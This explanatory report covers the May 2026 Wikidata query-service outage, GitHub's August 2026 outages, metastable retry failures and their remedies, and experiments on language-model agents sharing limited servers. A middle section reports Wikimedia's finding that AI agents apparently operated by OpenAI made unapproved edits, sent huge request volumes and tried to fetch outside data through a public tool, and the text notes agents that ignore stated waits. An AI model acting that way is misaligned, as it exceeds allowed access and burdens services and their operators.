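scrapers → overloaded database → refused updates → stale data → delayed bots on wikidata.org

| Link | Repair that cuts it | What the engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scrapers overload the database | Limit or block the scrapers | Ended the outage this way on Monday |
| 2. The overloaded database refuses updates | Exempt the updater from the throttle | Wrote a patch but postponed it |
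| 3. Without updates, the data goes stale | None while the refusals last | Let servers catch up out of public use |
| 4. Wikidata.org holds back bots because the data is stale | Stop counting the query service's lag | Had rejected this before the outage |

Blocking scrapers helps everyone, but the engineers have to find each new scraper first. Exempting the updater only has to be done once, and it would have kept the data fresh and the bots working. It would not have helped people whose queries timed out, and might have made things slightly worse for them, because updates also take processing time.

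The second link was a fault known since August 2017, when the throttle refused requests from an earlier version of the updater on one server and the updater stopped working. An engineer replied in Wikimedia Phabricator (2017) that "Updates should definitely be excluded." But this had happened only once, and the original report suggested that making the updater cope with refusals was probably better. Wikimedia has since replaced the updater, but the throttle still applied to the new one in 2026.

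According to a report on Wikimedia Phabricator, one user's mass edits produced about 50 updates a second and slowed down the query service. The engineer who reported the incident wanted to add a throttle to the updater. The engineer who wrote a simple patch in May 2026 didn't want to install it just before a weekend without first thinking through its side effects.

The fourth link was deliberate. *Remove Wikidata query service lag from Wikidata maxlag*, a proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator, would have removed this link once the faster updater was in place. One argument for the proposal was that "only well-behaved bots are actually throttled". The engineers kept the link because a flood of edits might one day overwhelm the new updater too. This makes sense when edits cause the lag, but in May other people's queries caused it, so holding back the bots could at most slow the backlog's growth.

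### The scraper missing from the sample

Friday's limits failed because the engineers based them on a sample of one in every 128 requests to all of Wikimedia's sites, and the sample hadn't captured one of the scrapers. A client that sends *n* requests appears in such a sample *n*/128 times on average. The chance that it doesn't appear at all is

chance of no appearance = (127/128)ⁿ

which is 46% for 100 requests and 0.04% for 1,000. A sample will therefore almost certainly include any client that sends thousands of requests, but that doesn't mean anyone will notice it. A thousand requests produce about eight entries, among those of everyone who reads Wikipedia. If each request is a query that runs for a full minute, they take almost 17 hours of processing. A bot that fetches 100,000 ordinary pages appears about 780 times and may cause much less work. A scraper that keeps changing its address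 and name is harder still to find, because its few entries don't look related.

Ranking clients by processing time would put those sending long-running queries at the top. On Monday the engineers checked the query service's own logs, which record all its traffic, and found the scraper.

They had met the same difficulty six months earlier, in the overload described in Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025). Their usual tools showed no obviously abusive traffic, so they searched the query logs directly. They banned a generically named client that seemed to send only malformed queries, but the overload had already passed, so they couldn't tell whether the ban made a difference. After the May outage, they decided that their emergency procedures should include instructions for reading the logs.

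### Were OpenAI's agents involved?

The engineers blamed "aggressive scrapers" and named no company. On October 5, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found activity by AI agents it believes OpenAI operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the statement. The agents had made millions of automated requests to Wikimedia's programming interfaces and crawled millions of pages, mainly from Wikidata and the media library Wikimedia Commons. They had also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the query service. The Foundation wrote that this traffic "may have contributed to a partial outage" in May.

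It also reported unapproved edits, nearly all on test pages, and failed attempts to use a public note-taking tool to fetch data from other websites. It found no evidence that the agents had coordinated through its systems or compromised them.

Some news reports went further than the Foundation. According to a Reuters story in Business Standard, *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), Wikimedia said that the agents seemed to have triggered the disruption. In the same story, OpenAI thanked Wikimedia for its "detailed findings" and said that the two were analysing the activity together. On October 7, RIA Novosti's *OpenAI не нашла доказательств связи своих ИИ-агентов са сбоем в Wikimedia* (2026) quoted the company as saying that its ongoing investigation had not established any effect on Wikimedia in May.

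The Foundation's figures can't settle the matter, because they don't show how many of the queries fell between May 7 and 11 or how much work each one took. Suppose the agents sent 300,000 queries during the outage, or about 0.9 a second. The queries would have kept less than a tenth of one processor busy if each took a tenth of a second, but 53 processors if each ran for the full minute. If the agents instead spread the same queries over several months, few would have fallen in those four days. According to Novaknown, Wikimedia hasn't said whether the scraper its engineers found on Monday was OpenAI's.

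*Wikimedia und OpenAI-Agenten* (Januschewsky, 2026) points out that OpenAI dates the start of its agents' misconduct to May, but stresses that this does not prove a connection to the outage. Scrapers had already taken the query service down completely in January, and several clients at once had strained it for five days in early April, so it could evidently fail without any new kind of client.

Tracing the traffic is difficult for both sides. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Selena Deckelmann, the Foundation's chief product and technology officer, complained of "the difficulty and effort involved". OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of records of its agents' activity, according to Bot Mutiny. Wikimedia's slides on bot traffic note that large companies don't always know what their own teams collect,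 and that some crawlers use false identities. The Foundation now wants AI companies to make their systems easy for websites to identify. Signed requests would do this for agents that follow their instructions, but an agent acting outside them might leave off the signature.

### A limit that hit everyone and didn't expire

The throttle at Wikimedia spread an existing overload, whereas GitHub's two incidents of April 9, 2026, which delayed most new sessions with its coding agent, began with the limits themselves. Besides the bug that applied one installation's limit to all users, a second bug kept a limit in force after it should have ended. GitHub explains that its software cached (stored) the fact that a limit had been reached, to avoid checking again, and used the stored answer for too long.

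Suppose an allowance renews on the hour, and a client uses it up at 10:50. The client should have to wait ten minutes. If the software stores "limit reached" for an hour, it refuses the client until 11:50, although a full allowance has been available since 11:00.

Delays of up to 54 minutes came in four waves, and about 22,700 jobs started late or failed. Although GitHub's engineers noticed the problem within 15 minutes, the first incident began at 09:05 UTC and the second ended at 20:36. They ended the delays partly by switching off the faulty cache.

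### Exemptions, scope and expiry

A throttle has to distinguish the programs a service needs from those that only use it. Exempting the essential ones altogether is risky, as the flood of 50 updates a second showed. It is safer to give the updater its own allowance of requests, large enough for ordinary editing, that outside queries can't use up. Someone also has to keep the list of essential programs current. Wikimedia's throttle had also at one time refused requests from a program that checks Wikidata's entries for errors, and an engineer wrote on Wikimedia Phabricator that the system was "reacting as it is told to do".

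A limit should also affect only the client that exceeded it. This is hard when abusive clients hide their identity, because engineers in a hurry then block by rough traits. During the January attacks, one such block rejected a user whose program made two requests an hour. A company that keeps its own copy of Wikidata reports in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Wikidata updater from wikidata-query-rdf is blocked* that Wikimedia's rules against abuse also began to block its updater around the end of 2025, even though the program gave its name and a contact address as the rules require.

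Finally, a refusal should end when the reason for it does, and the client needs a realistic estimate of when that will be. Two editing tools for Wikidata had opposite problems. A March 2026 log on Wikimedia Phabricator shows the bot software Pywikibot receiving waits of about five seconds at a time from wikidata.org. Pywikibot stopped retrying after 15 waits, which totaled less than two and a half minutes, but the lag lasted much longer. QuickStatements 3.0, which makes edits in bulk, received waits of up to six hours in January, although each user was allowed 90 edits a minute. Its developer considered this unreasonable and changed the program to ignore the stated waits and use its own exponential backoff. An AI agent that writes its own retry code could make the same change within seconds, without being malicious.

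## GitHub's outages of August 2026 and overloads that sustain themselves

During the Wikidata outage, scrapers kept sending queries until engineers found and blocked the last of them. An overload can also continue after the extra demand ends, because clients retry failed requests or because the overload has reduced the system's capacity. At least two of GitHub's outages in August 2026 followed this pattern.

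### Growth that outran the plans

In October 2025, GitHub started work on a tenfold increase in capacity, and by February 2026 it had raised the target to thirtyfold. GitHub attributes the growth in traffic largely to AI-assisted and agentic development. Its monthly totals kept rising between April and August, as charts in GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) show:

| Monthly total | April 2026 | August 2026 |
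|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes to code) | 1.4 billion | 2.9 billion |
| Merged pull requests (accepted proposals to change code) | 90 million | 130 million |
| New repositories (code projects) | 20 million | 24 million |

These totals also include people's own work and older kinds of automation, so they don't show how much of the growth came from agents. According to GitHub, even a single pull request may involve a dozen systems, including storage, search, notifications and several databases. The company had added more than three million processor cores by August, but some components were still running close to their limits.

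### Three outages in August

The first outage began on August 6 with a routine update to GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs, such as software tests, when someone changes code. The update replaced running copies of a program with new ones, which briefly reduced capacity at one site. Traffic shifted to the other sites and overloaded them. Helper programs that relay traffic between services ran out of memory and restarted, and errors spread across several clusters of servers. GitHub reports that its engineers undid the update and confirmed that the new code wasn't at fault. They then spent about two hours adding capacity and throttling incoming work.

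By then there was a large backlog of jobs, and a hidden bug made it harder to clear. Runners, the machines that carry out the jobs, received jobs that GitHub had already revoked, and kept retrying them instead of taking valid ones. When runners are stuck, fewer are left to work on the backlog, so more jobs wait, and if some of those are revoked too, more runners get stuck. The engineers had to change the software so that runners stopped trying to get invalid jobs. The outage lasted almost eleven hours.

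On August 17, traffic to GitHub's data centre in the central United States reached a new peak, and a helper program hit its limit on simultaneous requests. More copies of the helper should have started automatically, but the scaling rule monitored only the main service. Requests backed up until four load balancers also reached their limits. Logins passed through these machines, so the failure affected most of the site. Pulsetic's *Incident with GitHub.com* (2026), a copy of GitHub's status log, records that about 20% of requests to the website and APIs failed at the peak, along with half of some kinds of download.

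The engineers moved some traffic to Virginia and stopped the load-balancing software on all four machines at once. Most services recovered about three hours after the start, but the service that issues access tokens for Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, took another four and a half hours. Slow replies had triggered a bug in VS Code, a widely used code editor, that made it send many new requests after a single failure. Traffic to the token service, normally 7,000 to 9,000 requests a second, rose to between 70,000 and 100,000.

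*Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026), a reliability engineer's commentary, points out that GitHub had two separate retry problems that day. Its own gateway, which passes requests to internal services, was also retrying too much. The engineers could change the gateway, but they couldn't update everyone's copy of VS Code during an outage. They blocked token requests at the load balancers with a 403 "Forbidden" reply, then gradually let traffic back in, one site at a time.

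The third outage, on August 26, lasted just under three hours. A burst of events reached GitHub Actions at the daily peak, when a shared database was already near its limit. Queries slowed, and the service that assigns jobs to runners fell behind. Switching to another copy of the database helped only partly. Engineers then throttled incoming events by hand, but at first they set the limits slightly too high to protect the database fully. Once the database recovered, they raised the limits in steps. GitHub had no circuit breaker to throttle this work automatically when the database showed signs of stress, and now plans to add one.

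Vlad Fedorov, GitHub's technology chief, described the first two outages as "capacity failures at their core". Alejandro Forero Cuervo, who wrote about Google's methods for handling overload, disagreed in a comment quoted in *GitHub Outage* (Tsai, 2026). He argued that no system has infinite capacity, so the real fault is that this one collapses when demand exceeds capacity, instead of getting gradually worse. The Copilot figures support his argument, because even with five times the capacity it normally needed, the token service couldn't have answered ten times its normal traffic.

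### How retries keep an overload going

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) coined the term "metastable failure" in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, drawing on examples from Facebook. They call whatever keeps the overload going the sustaining effect. Brooker (2021) recommended the paper but thought it overstated how new the idea was, since people in control engineering, health care and other fields already knew such problems well. The congestion collapse of 1986 had the same structure, with duplicate packets as the sustaining effect.

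Suppose a service can complete 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 600. It answers them in order of arrival. Clients wait two seconds for an answer and then try again, up to three attempts in all. One day the service stalls for three seconds:

1. During the stall, 1,800 first attempts arrive. In the last of the three seconds, 600 second attempts join them, so 2,400 requests are waiting when the service resumes.
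2. At 1,000 a second, a new request has to wait 2.4 seconds. Its client gives up after two.
3. The service works through the queue at full speed, but every answer arrives too late. Every client therefore uses all three attempts, and demand rises to 1,800 a second.
4. The queue now grows by 800 a second. A minute later, about 50,000 requests are waiting.

Goodput is still zero long after the stall ended, even though users are asking for no more than usual. If the stall had lasted only one second, 600 requests would have been waiting, and the service would have answered all of them in time. Recovery depends on whether the wait in the queue grows longer than clients are willing to wait.

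The servers that run language models can fail in the same way. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test in which a short pulse of extra requests overloaded a model server. Afterwards, new calls arrived at only 60% of the server's capacity, as in the example, but retries kept refilling its queue. The server still hadn't recovered when the 12-minute observation period ended, even though it cancelled calls whose clients had given up.

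Retries also multiply between layers. Suppose a web page calls a service, which calls a second service, which queries a database, and the page and both services each try up to four times. If the database keeps failing, one click can cause

4 × 4 × 4 = 64

queries, more than twice the 27 that three attempts per layer would cause.

### How much load is safe

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, worked out how low a system's normal load must be for it to recover from any temporary overload. In the simplest case, where an overload increases demand but leaves capacity unchanged, the limit is

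safe load = capacity / greatest possible amplification

If a service can complete 1,000 requests a second and its clients make up to three attempts at each request, it is safe from self-sustaining overload below 333 new requests a second. If each request can turn into as many as 64 attempts, the service is safe only below 16 new requests a second. If clients retry without limit, it isn't safe at any load.

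Bronson and colleagues call a system vulnerable when its load is above the safe level. It works normally until a large enough or long enough trigger occurs. Most operators accept this, because staying below the limit would leave much of their hardware idle. In our example, two thirds of the capacity would normally go unused. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90% of all requests, so together they can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, all 3,000 requests a second reach the database. It may then answer so slowly that requests time out, and the cache never gets the answers it needs to refill.

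An overload can also sustain itself by reducing a system's capacity. During a test at Twitter, engineers increased the load on an important service, and more of its requests began to fail. They later cut the load to more than 20% below its pre-peak level, but the success rate kept falling until they restarted the service. Huang and colleagues explain that the long queue of requests filled the computers' memory, so the software spent more time clearing out data it no longer needed, which slowed the work and kept the queue long.

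In hundreds of public incident reports, Huang and colleagues found 21 or 22 metastable failures (the paper gives both numbers) at 11 organisations:

- **Triggers:** About 45% began with engineers' errors or hidden bugs, and about 35% involved a surge in load. Many had more than one trigger.
- **Sustaining effects:** Retries sustained more than half of the failures.
- **Duration:** Outages of four to ten hours were the most common. The longest, at IBM, lasted over three days.
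- **Recovery:** In over half of the cases, engineers had to reduce the load.

At least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable. The survey covers only failures serious enough for a public report, so it doesn't show how often smaller overloads end by themselves. In some of these failures, Huang and colleagues had to infer the sustaining effect from sparse details. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls metastable failures rare overall but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages.

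GitHub's outage of August 17 fits the definition best, because the token service stayed overloaded for hours after most of the site had recovered. On August 6, stuck runners reduced the capacity for valid work, much as memory clearing did at Twitter. The August 26 outage is less clear, because GitHub wrote that the burst pushed the database past a "tipping point" but did not say whether the overload would have ended with the burst. One planned repair suggests a possible loop, in which the software sends some queries to the main database when its copies fall behind, which can add to an existing overload.

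### When everything reconnects at once

Large cloud companies have had similar trouble with their own programs. An AWS outage began late in the evening of October 19, 2025, Pacific time, when two copies of a program simultaneously updated the address records of DynamoDB, a database service. An error in the order of the updates left the record for the Virginia region empty, so other programs couldn't find the database there. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) counts 141 affected AWS services.

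According to Amazon's account, engineers had restored the address by 2:25 a.m., but one of those services, EC2, then collapsed. EC2 rents out virtual machines and keeps a lease on each physical server that hosts them. It needs DynamoDB to maintain these leases, and many had expired. When the database returned, EC2's management system tried to renew so many leases across the region that renewals timed out before they finished, then went back into the queue. Amazon called this "congestive collapse". Its engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they began to throttle incoming work and restart some of the management servers, which emptied those servers' queues. EC2 had its leases back by 5:28 a.m., but a backlog of network changes and the remaining throttles kept it from working normally until the afternoon.

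Google Cloud's outage on June 12, 2025, began in Service Control, which checks whether requests have permission and are within their quotas. A policy with blank fields spread to every region within seconds, and recently added code crashed when it read them. According to Google's incident report, engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had disabled the faulty code everywhere about 40 minutes after the start. But in the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all had to read. Google acknowledged that Service Control lacked exponential backoff with jitter. Engineers slowed the rate at which copies could start and sent some of the traffic to other databases. Recovery in the central US region took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

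In both cases, repairing the original fault led many programs to request the same service at once. The companies ended the overloads by admitting the requests more slowly, which they could do because the programs were their own. Jitter would have suited Google's problem, because the copies needed the database mainly while they were starting. AWS probably also needed to cap the number of renewals in progress, since each one took too long while the system was working on so many others.

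### What each remedy does to the example

The table applies the main remedies to the stalled service, after demand has reached 1,800 requests a second:

| Remedy | Effect in the example | Who has to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Retry budget of 10% | Demand falls to about 660 a second | Clients |
| Jitter | Average demand stays at 1,800 | Clients |
| Circuit breaker in the client | Demand falls sharply while calls are blocked | Clients |
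| Answering the newest requests first | Demand returns to 600 within several seconds | Operator |
| Blocking requests, then readmitting them gradually | Demand reaching the service rises only as fast as the operator allows | Operator |

A **retry budget** limits retries to a fixed proportion of a client's requests. Google's *Handling Overload* gives the example of 10%. At that level, 600 requests a second cause at most about 60 retries a second, so the service can use its remaining capacity to clear the 50,000 waiting requests in about two and a half minutes. Budgets also prevent most of the multiplication of retries between layers. If each of three layers adds at most 10%, the load rises by at most about a third (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.33) instead of 64-fold.

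Retries hide many small faults from users. Banning them would be simpler than limiting them, but would lose this benefit. In August 2025, retries at first hid connection problems in GitHub's search system, but queues of retries then overwhelmed the load balancers. A retry budget keeps the benefit when few requests fail and limits the damage when many do. After the outages of August 2026, GitHub began to apply retry limits, retry budgets and varied timeouts to calls between its own services.

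Retry budgets work less well for many small clients. A program that sends thousands of requests can easily keep retries below 10% of them, but an agent that sends one request exceeds that limit with its first retry. If the rules allow every agent at least one retry, 20,000 agents with one request each can still double the load. A company that runs many agents could give them a shared budget, but agents with unrelated principals have nobody to keep a joint count.

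An operator can also enforce a retry budget at its own gateway. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* describes one such system, Arolla, which admits fewer retries as the service behind it gets worse. The paper itself tested controls that refused a retry, or attached it to the call it repeated, before the model server scheduled it. All of these controls require the operator to recognise a retry, and an agent that rewords its question after a failure sends what looks like a new request.

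Jitter helps after a restart like Google's, but it doesn't reduce the number of retries, so it can't end an overload in which average demand exceeds capacity.

**Circuit breakers** can reduce demand almost to nothing, but they need a reliable sign of trouble. On May 5, 2026, one of GitHub's own systems hit an internal rate limit while starting new machines. It didn't back off because its software didn't treat the response code it received as a reason to slow down. About 13.5% of jobs requesting a standard runner in the affected region failed. A circuit breaker that counted only certain codes could miss an overload in the same way.

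When a circuit breaker starts allowing calls again, it can also release a crowd. Google's *Handling Overload* describes a gentler method, in which each client drops some of its own requests without sending them. Over the last two minutes, the client counts the requests it wanted to send and those the server accepted. It then drops each new request with the probability

chance of dropping = (requests − 2 × accepted) / (requests + 1)

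or zero if the result is negative. If the server accepted 300 of 1,000, the client drops about 40% of new requests. As the server accepts more, the client gradually sends more. Once again, only a client that runs this code slows down.

**Answering the newest requests first** works even if no client changes its behaviour. In the example, new requests get answers within the two seconds, so their clients stop retrying. The oldest requests wait longest, but their clients have already given up, so the service can discard them. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* also tests this order on a model server and compares it to a method used at Facebook.

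But serving the newest requests first favours clients that resend them. An agent that resends its request every tenth of a second always has a copy near the front, while a client that sends once and waits falls further behind. The operator could count only the first copy of each client's request, but that again requires it to recognise both the client and the repeat. The method also can't serve everyone if first attempts alone exceed capacity.

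**Gradual readmission** lets an operator control how quickly clients return. Suppose the example service has recovered, and 48,000 clients are waiting to come back in addition to the usual 600 requests a second. The service can take at most 400 of them a second, so readmitting them all takes at least two minutes. If they return faster than that for long enough, the wait again becomes longer than clients will tolerate. Operators rarely know the exact capacity of a damaged system, so GitHub's engineers raised their limits in steps and checked the effect each time.

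### Clients that nobody can update

Retry budgets, jitter and client-side circuit breakers are easiest to introduce inside one company, because its engineers can change both the calling program and the service it calls. In the three-layer example, an operator that controls both services could stop them from retrying. The web page could then cause at most four queries per click instead of 64, even if its author changed nothing.

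The VS Code bug shows how hard the outermost layer is to fix, even under good conditions. Microsoft makes VS Code and owns GitHub, so it could correct the program, but the correction couldn't reach enough users in time to end the outage. If the agents had many owners, GitHub might have to find and persuade hundreds of developers. Some agents also write their own retry code for a single task.

For those clients, an operator has to rely mainly on refusing requests, discarding old ones and readmitting traffic slowly. These methods protect the service but don't reduce the agents' demand, so the work they require rises with the number of retries. Suppose refusing a request takes a hundredth of the work of answering it. A server that can answer 1,000 requests a second would then spend all its time on refusals if it received 100,000 a second, which is what 20,000 agents would send if each retried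 five times a second. Blocking requests at load balancers, as GitHub did, spares the service behind them, but the load balancers then need enough capacity to refuse all the requests.

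## Experiments with language-model agents choosing among limited servers

Agents can overload one server while another sits idle, even if none is hostile or faulty and each sends only one request at a time. Outage reports rarely reveal how this happens, because server logs record requests but not how the senders chose where to send them. In 2026, several research groups therefore gave language-model agents a limited resource to share and watched how they divided it.

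### The El Farol problem

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who each decide every week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 people come. Each person knows how many came in past weeks but not what the others plan to do.

When everyone acts on the same forecast, the forecast turns out wrong. If all 100 people expect a quiet evening at the bar, they all go and it is packed, and if they all expect a crowd, they stay home and it is empty.

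Arthur simulated people who each had a random handful of simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and followed whichever had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept fluctuating, but it averaged 60. When too many people used rules that predicted a crowd, few came, so those rules lost accuracy and people stopped using them. This works only if people have different rules, because with the same rules and the same history, all 100 would make the same choice.

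Identical people can still share the bar if they choose at random. According to a review of such games, *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013), in the equilibrium for a single evening each person goes with probability 60/100. Attendance then averages 60 and typically differs from that by about five.

### Sixteen jobs and two servers

Agents that run on the same model and read the same status page are much like bar-goers who follow identical rules. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and four rounds to finish it. In each round, an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. Server A could complete six jobs a round and server B two. If a server received more jobs than it could complete, it chose among them by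 lottery and rejected the rest, which agents could resubmit in the next round. Each agent was told to finish its own job and couldn't communicate with the others.

In one test, both servers worked throughout, and the agents ran on GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, with its reasoning switched off. They could all see how many requests each server had received, completed and rejected in the previous round. All 12 groups moved in step:

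| Round | Requests | Jobs completed | Jobs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 to A | 6 | 10 |
| Second | 10 to B | 2 | 8 |
| Third | 8 to A | 6 | 2 |
| Fourth | The last 2 | 2 | 0 |

The counts correctly showed the ten rejected agents that A was crowded and B was empty. Switching to B would have been a good move for any one of them alone, but all ten switched. Jobs finished an average of 1.25 rounds later than if they had been served immediately. When Ezaki and colleagues hid the counts, most rejected agents tried A again, and the average delay fell to 0.83 rounds. If the group had kept both servers full, every job would have finished within two rounds, with an average delay of half a round.

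The counts helped when a server failed. In the main experiment, server A was down for only the first two rounds, but the status report lagged by two rounds and listed A as unavailable until the end. If one agent got a job through at A, the others could see from the counts that A was working again. With one version of the report, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 20% of their deadlines when they could see the counts and 74% when they couldn't.

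Ezaki and colleagues tested whether any agent would be the first to try A by having code send every job to B for two rounds, then letting 12 agents choose freely. When the instructions didn't mention that A might recover, none of 1,152 decisions went to A. When they included a 69-word description of how A could recover, the share of agents that tried A depended on the layout of the status report. It was about 1% with a compact report, but 58% for Luna agents and 99% for Haiku agents with a longer report that gave each server's figures their own time stamp. The Luna groups completed more jobs than the Haiku groups (7.5 of a possible eight, against 6.1) because some Luna agents stayed at B.

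### Nine jobs and room for eight

The cost of choosing alike is easiest to see in the last round. Ezaki and colleagues scripted the first three rounds so that nine jobs remained, then gave the agents a record showing that A had just completed a job. The servers could complete eight of the nine jobs, but only if the agents split up:

| Agents choosing A | Agents choosing B | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
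| 9 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 7 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |

The nine agents received identical prompts and couldn't see one another's choices. If each independently chooses A with probability *p*, the group completes the most jobs on average, 7.4, when *p* is about 0.74. At that probability, there is a 54% chance that six or seven agents choose A, which fills all eight places.

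Purely selfish agents who knew the numbers would each choose A with probability 0.81, which makes the chance of success equal at both servers, and would complete 7.3 jobs on average. They wouldn't all choose A, because if the other eight did, the ninth would have a six-in-nine chance there and would be certain to succeed at B. Self-interest therefore doesn't explain why a group would do much worse than 7.3 jobs.

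With the record, none of the five models tested reached 7.4 completed jobs. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent almost every request to server A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent 68% of its requests to B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9. Sol and Opus had time to reason before answering, so a lack of reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Telling the agents that nine jobs remained didn't help either, and Haiku still chose A every time.

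The record was correct and sometimes very useful. Sol completed only 2.1 jobs without it. But Luna and Haiku gained almost nothing from it, because about half their agents chose A without it, which divided the jobs about as well as everyone choosing A.

Crowding doesn't always waste capacity. Ezaki and colleagues give the number of jobs lost when everyone chooses A as

jobs lost = min(*n*, *h* × (*a* + *b*)) − min(*n*, *h* × *a*)

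where *n* is the number of jobs, *h* the rounds left, and *a* and *b* the two capacities. With nine jobs and one round, this is 8 − 6 = 2. With a second round it is 9 − 9 = 0, because A can finish all nine jobs alone. Haiku's results matched the formula exactly. Agents that move together can therefore look harmless until demand is high or deadlines are short.

### Different numbers for different agents

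Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number between 0 and 1 to each prompt without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one. The two arrangements used the same set of prompts and differed only in which prompts were grouped together.

| Model | Jobs completed with no number | Same number for all nine | Nine different numbers |
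|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 6.0 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemini | 5.0 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| Luna | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Haiku | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Sol chose A about 73% of the time in both arrangements. With a common number, however, agents in the same group tended to make the same choice. Every agent chose A in 17 of 24 groups, and most chose B in the other seven. In a separate test with different numbers, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7 and usually chose B when it was higher. Sol used the number as a rule for splitting up without being asked to.

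Haiku ignored the numbers until it was told how to use them. When agents with numbers below 0.22 were told to choose B and the rest to choose A, Haiku and Sol followed the rule exactly and completed about 7.5 jobs. A rule that covered only the low numbers backfired with Luna, because many of the agents left free to choose also chose B.

Network engineers found the same remedy much earlier. In 1994, Floyd and Jacobson showed that routers sending each other regular updates can become synchronized without anyone coordinating them, and recommended randomizing the intervals between updates. Adding random delays to retries, known as jitter, similarly keeps clients from retrying at the same time.

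An agent told to act at random may not do so. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of four agents had to decide separately whether to take part in something, with a target of one third taking part. Each prompt contained an identifier, a long string of random digits. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to divide this number by the largest possible value and take part if the result was below a third. This worked well when each agent had its own random identifier. When all four shared one, about 90% of groups were unanimous, compared with about 20% if the agents had chosen independently.

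A common type of identifier that begins with its creation time caused a different failure. Identifiers created in 2026 all have low values, so around 94% of agents took part. Telling the agents to choose "at random and independently" reduced the problem, but more than 60% of groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous.

The models did much better when the surrounding program drew the random number. In a task that required sending 1% of customer requests to human review, four models followed such a draw in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases. Ezaki and colleagues therefore recommend generating randomness in ordinary code and giving it to the model. An agent that invents its own "random" wait after a refusal might derive it from the time or from an error code that thousands of other agents also received.

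A service can also supply the randomness by giving each agent it turns away a different time to wait. If it spreads the waits of 10,000 agents evenly over 100 seconds, about 100 will return each second. This requires no change to the agents' software, although an agent can ignore the stated wait.

### A warning that everyone reads

Another experiment by the same researchers, *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), comes close to Arthur's problem. Each day, 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads. The trip took 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of agents on the same road, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. The agents remembered their own last five trips, and some groups also received a daily message:

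| Daily message | Typical travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The same, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to it | 95 minutes |

Without a message, nearly all the agents changed roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth. With the warning, about 96% of them stayed on the crowded road because they expected everyone else to leave it. Any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching. They kept acting on the same expectation for all 100 rounds, even though it proved wrong day after day. Arthur's simulated people, by contrast, got out of such patterns by dropping rules that failed.

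People did better than the agents, and twelve groups of 20 people stayed close to an even split whether they saw the travel times or the warning. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and five people, travel times averaged 80 minutes for the agents and 44 minutes for the people.

Warnings helped when only some of the agents received them. In groups of 20 where the unwarned agents saw the previous day's travel times, warning five agents reduced the typical trip from 71 to 65 minutes, while warning all 20 raised it to 95. The same warning can spread demand or concentrate it, depending on how many agents read it, and the operator of a status page has little control over that number.

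### Does more intelligence make overload worse?

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) argues that more sophisticated populations of agents cause more overload when capacity is scarce and less when it is plentiful. In his experiment, seven agents competed for a resource with room for between one and six of them. The simplest population overloaded it least when there was room for fewer than about half the agents, and the most sophisticated populations overloaded it least when there was room for more.

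The sophisticated agents were far less capable than the title suggests. They used old language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the models didn't reason about the resource. Each model only predicted the next demand figure from a list of recent ones. Outside code used the prediction to estimate the chance that demand would fit, then made a weighted random choice about whether the agent would ask for access. "Followers" tended to ask when the model predicted there would be room, and "anti-followers" when it didn't. The most sophisticated populations mixed different models, adjusted these tendencies through trial and error, and in one version formed groups of similar agents.

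The simplest population didn't run language models at all. Johnson calculated its results on the assumption that each agent asks for access with probability

*p* = capacity / number of agents

so its average demand always equals the capacity. The formula contains the two numbers that, according to Johnson, the agents don't know. He suggests that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give the cars identical cheap software, but that software would work as described only if it knew there were two stations and seven cars.

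Nothing comparable matched the sophisticated populations' demand to the capacity. Their tendencies to follow or oppose the forecast averaged one half at the start, so with a common forecast they would make 3.5 requests on average, whatever the forecast was. Johnson reports that demand in the version with groups stayed around three or four even when there was room for more. Seven agents that ignore the capacity and toss fair coins also make 3.5 requests on average. Here is how often each kind of coin would overload the resource:

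| Capacity | Coin matched to capacity | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
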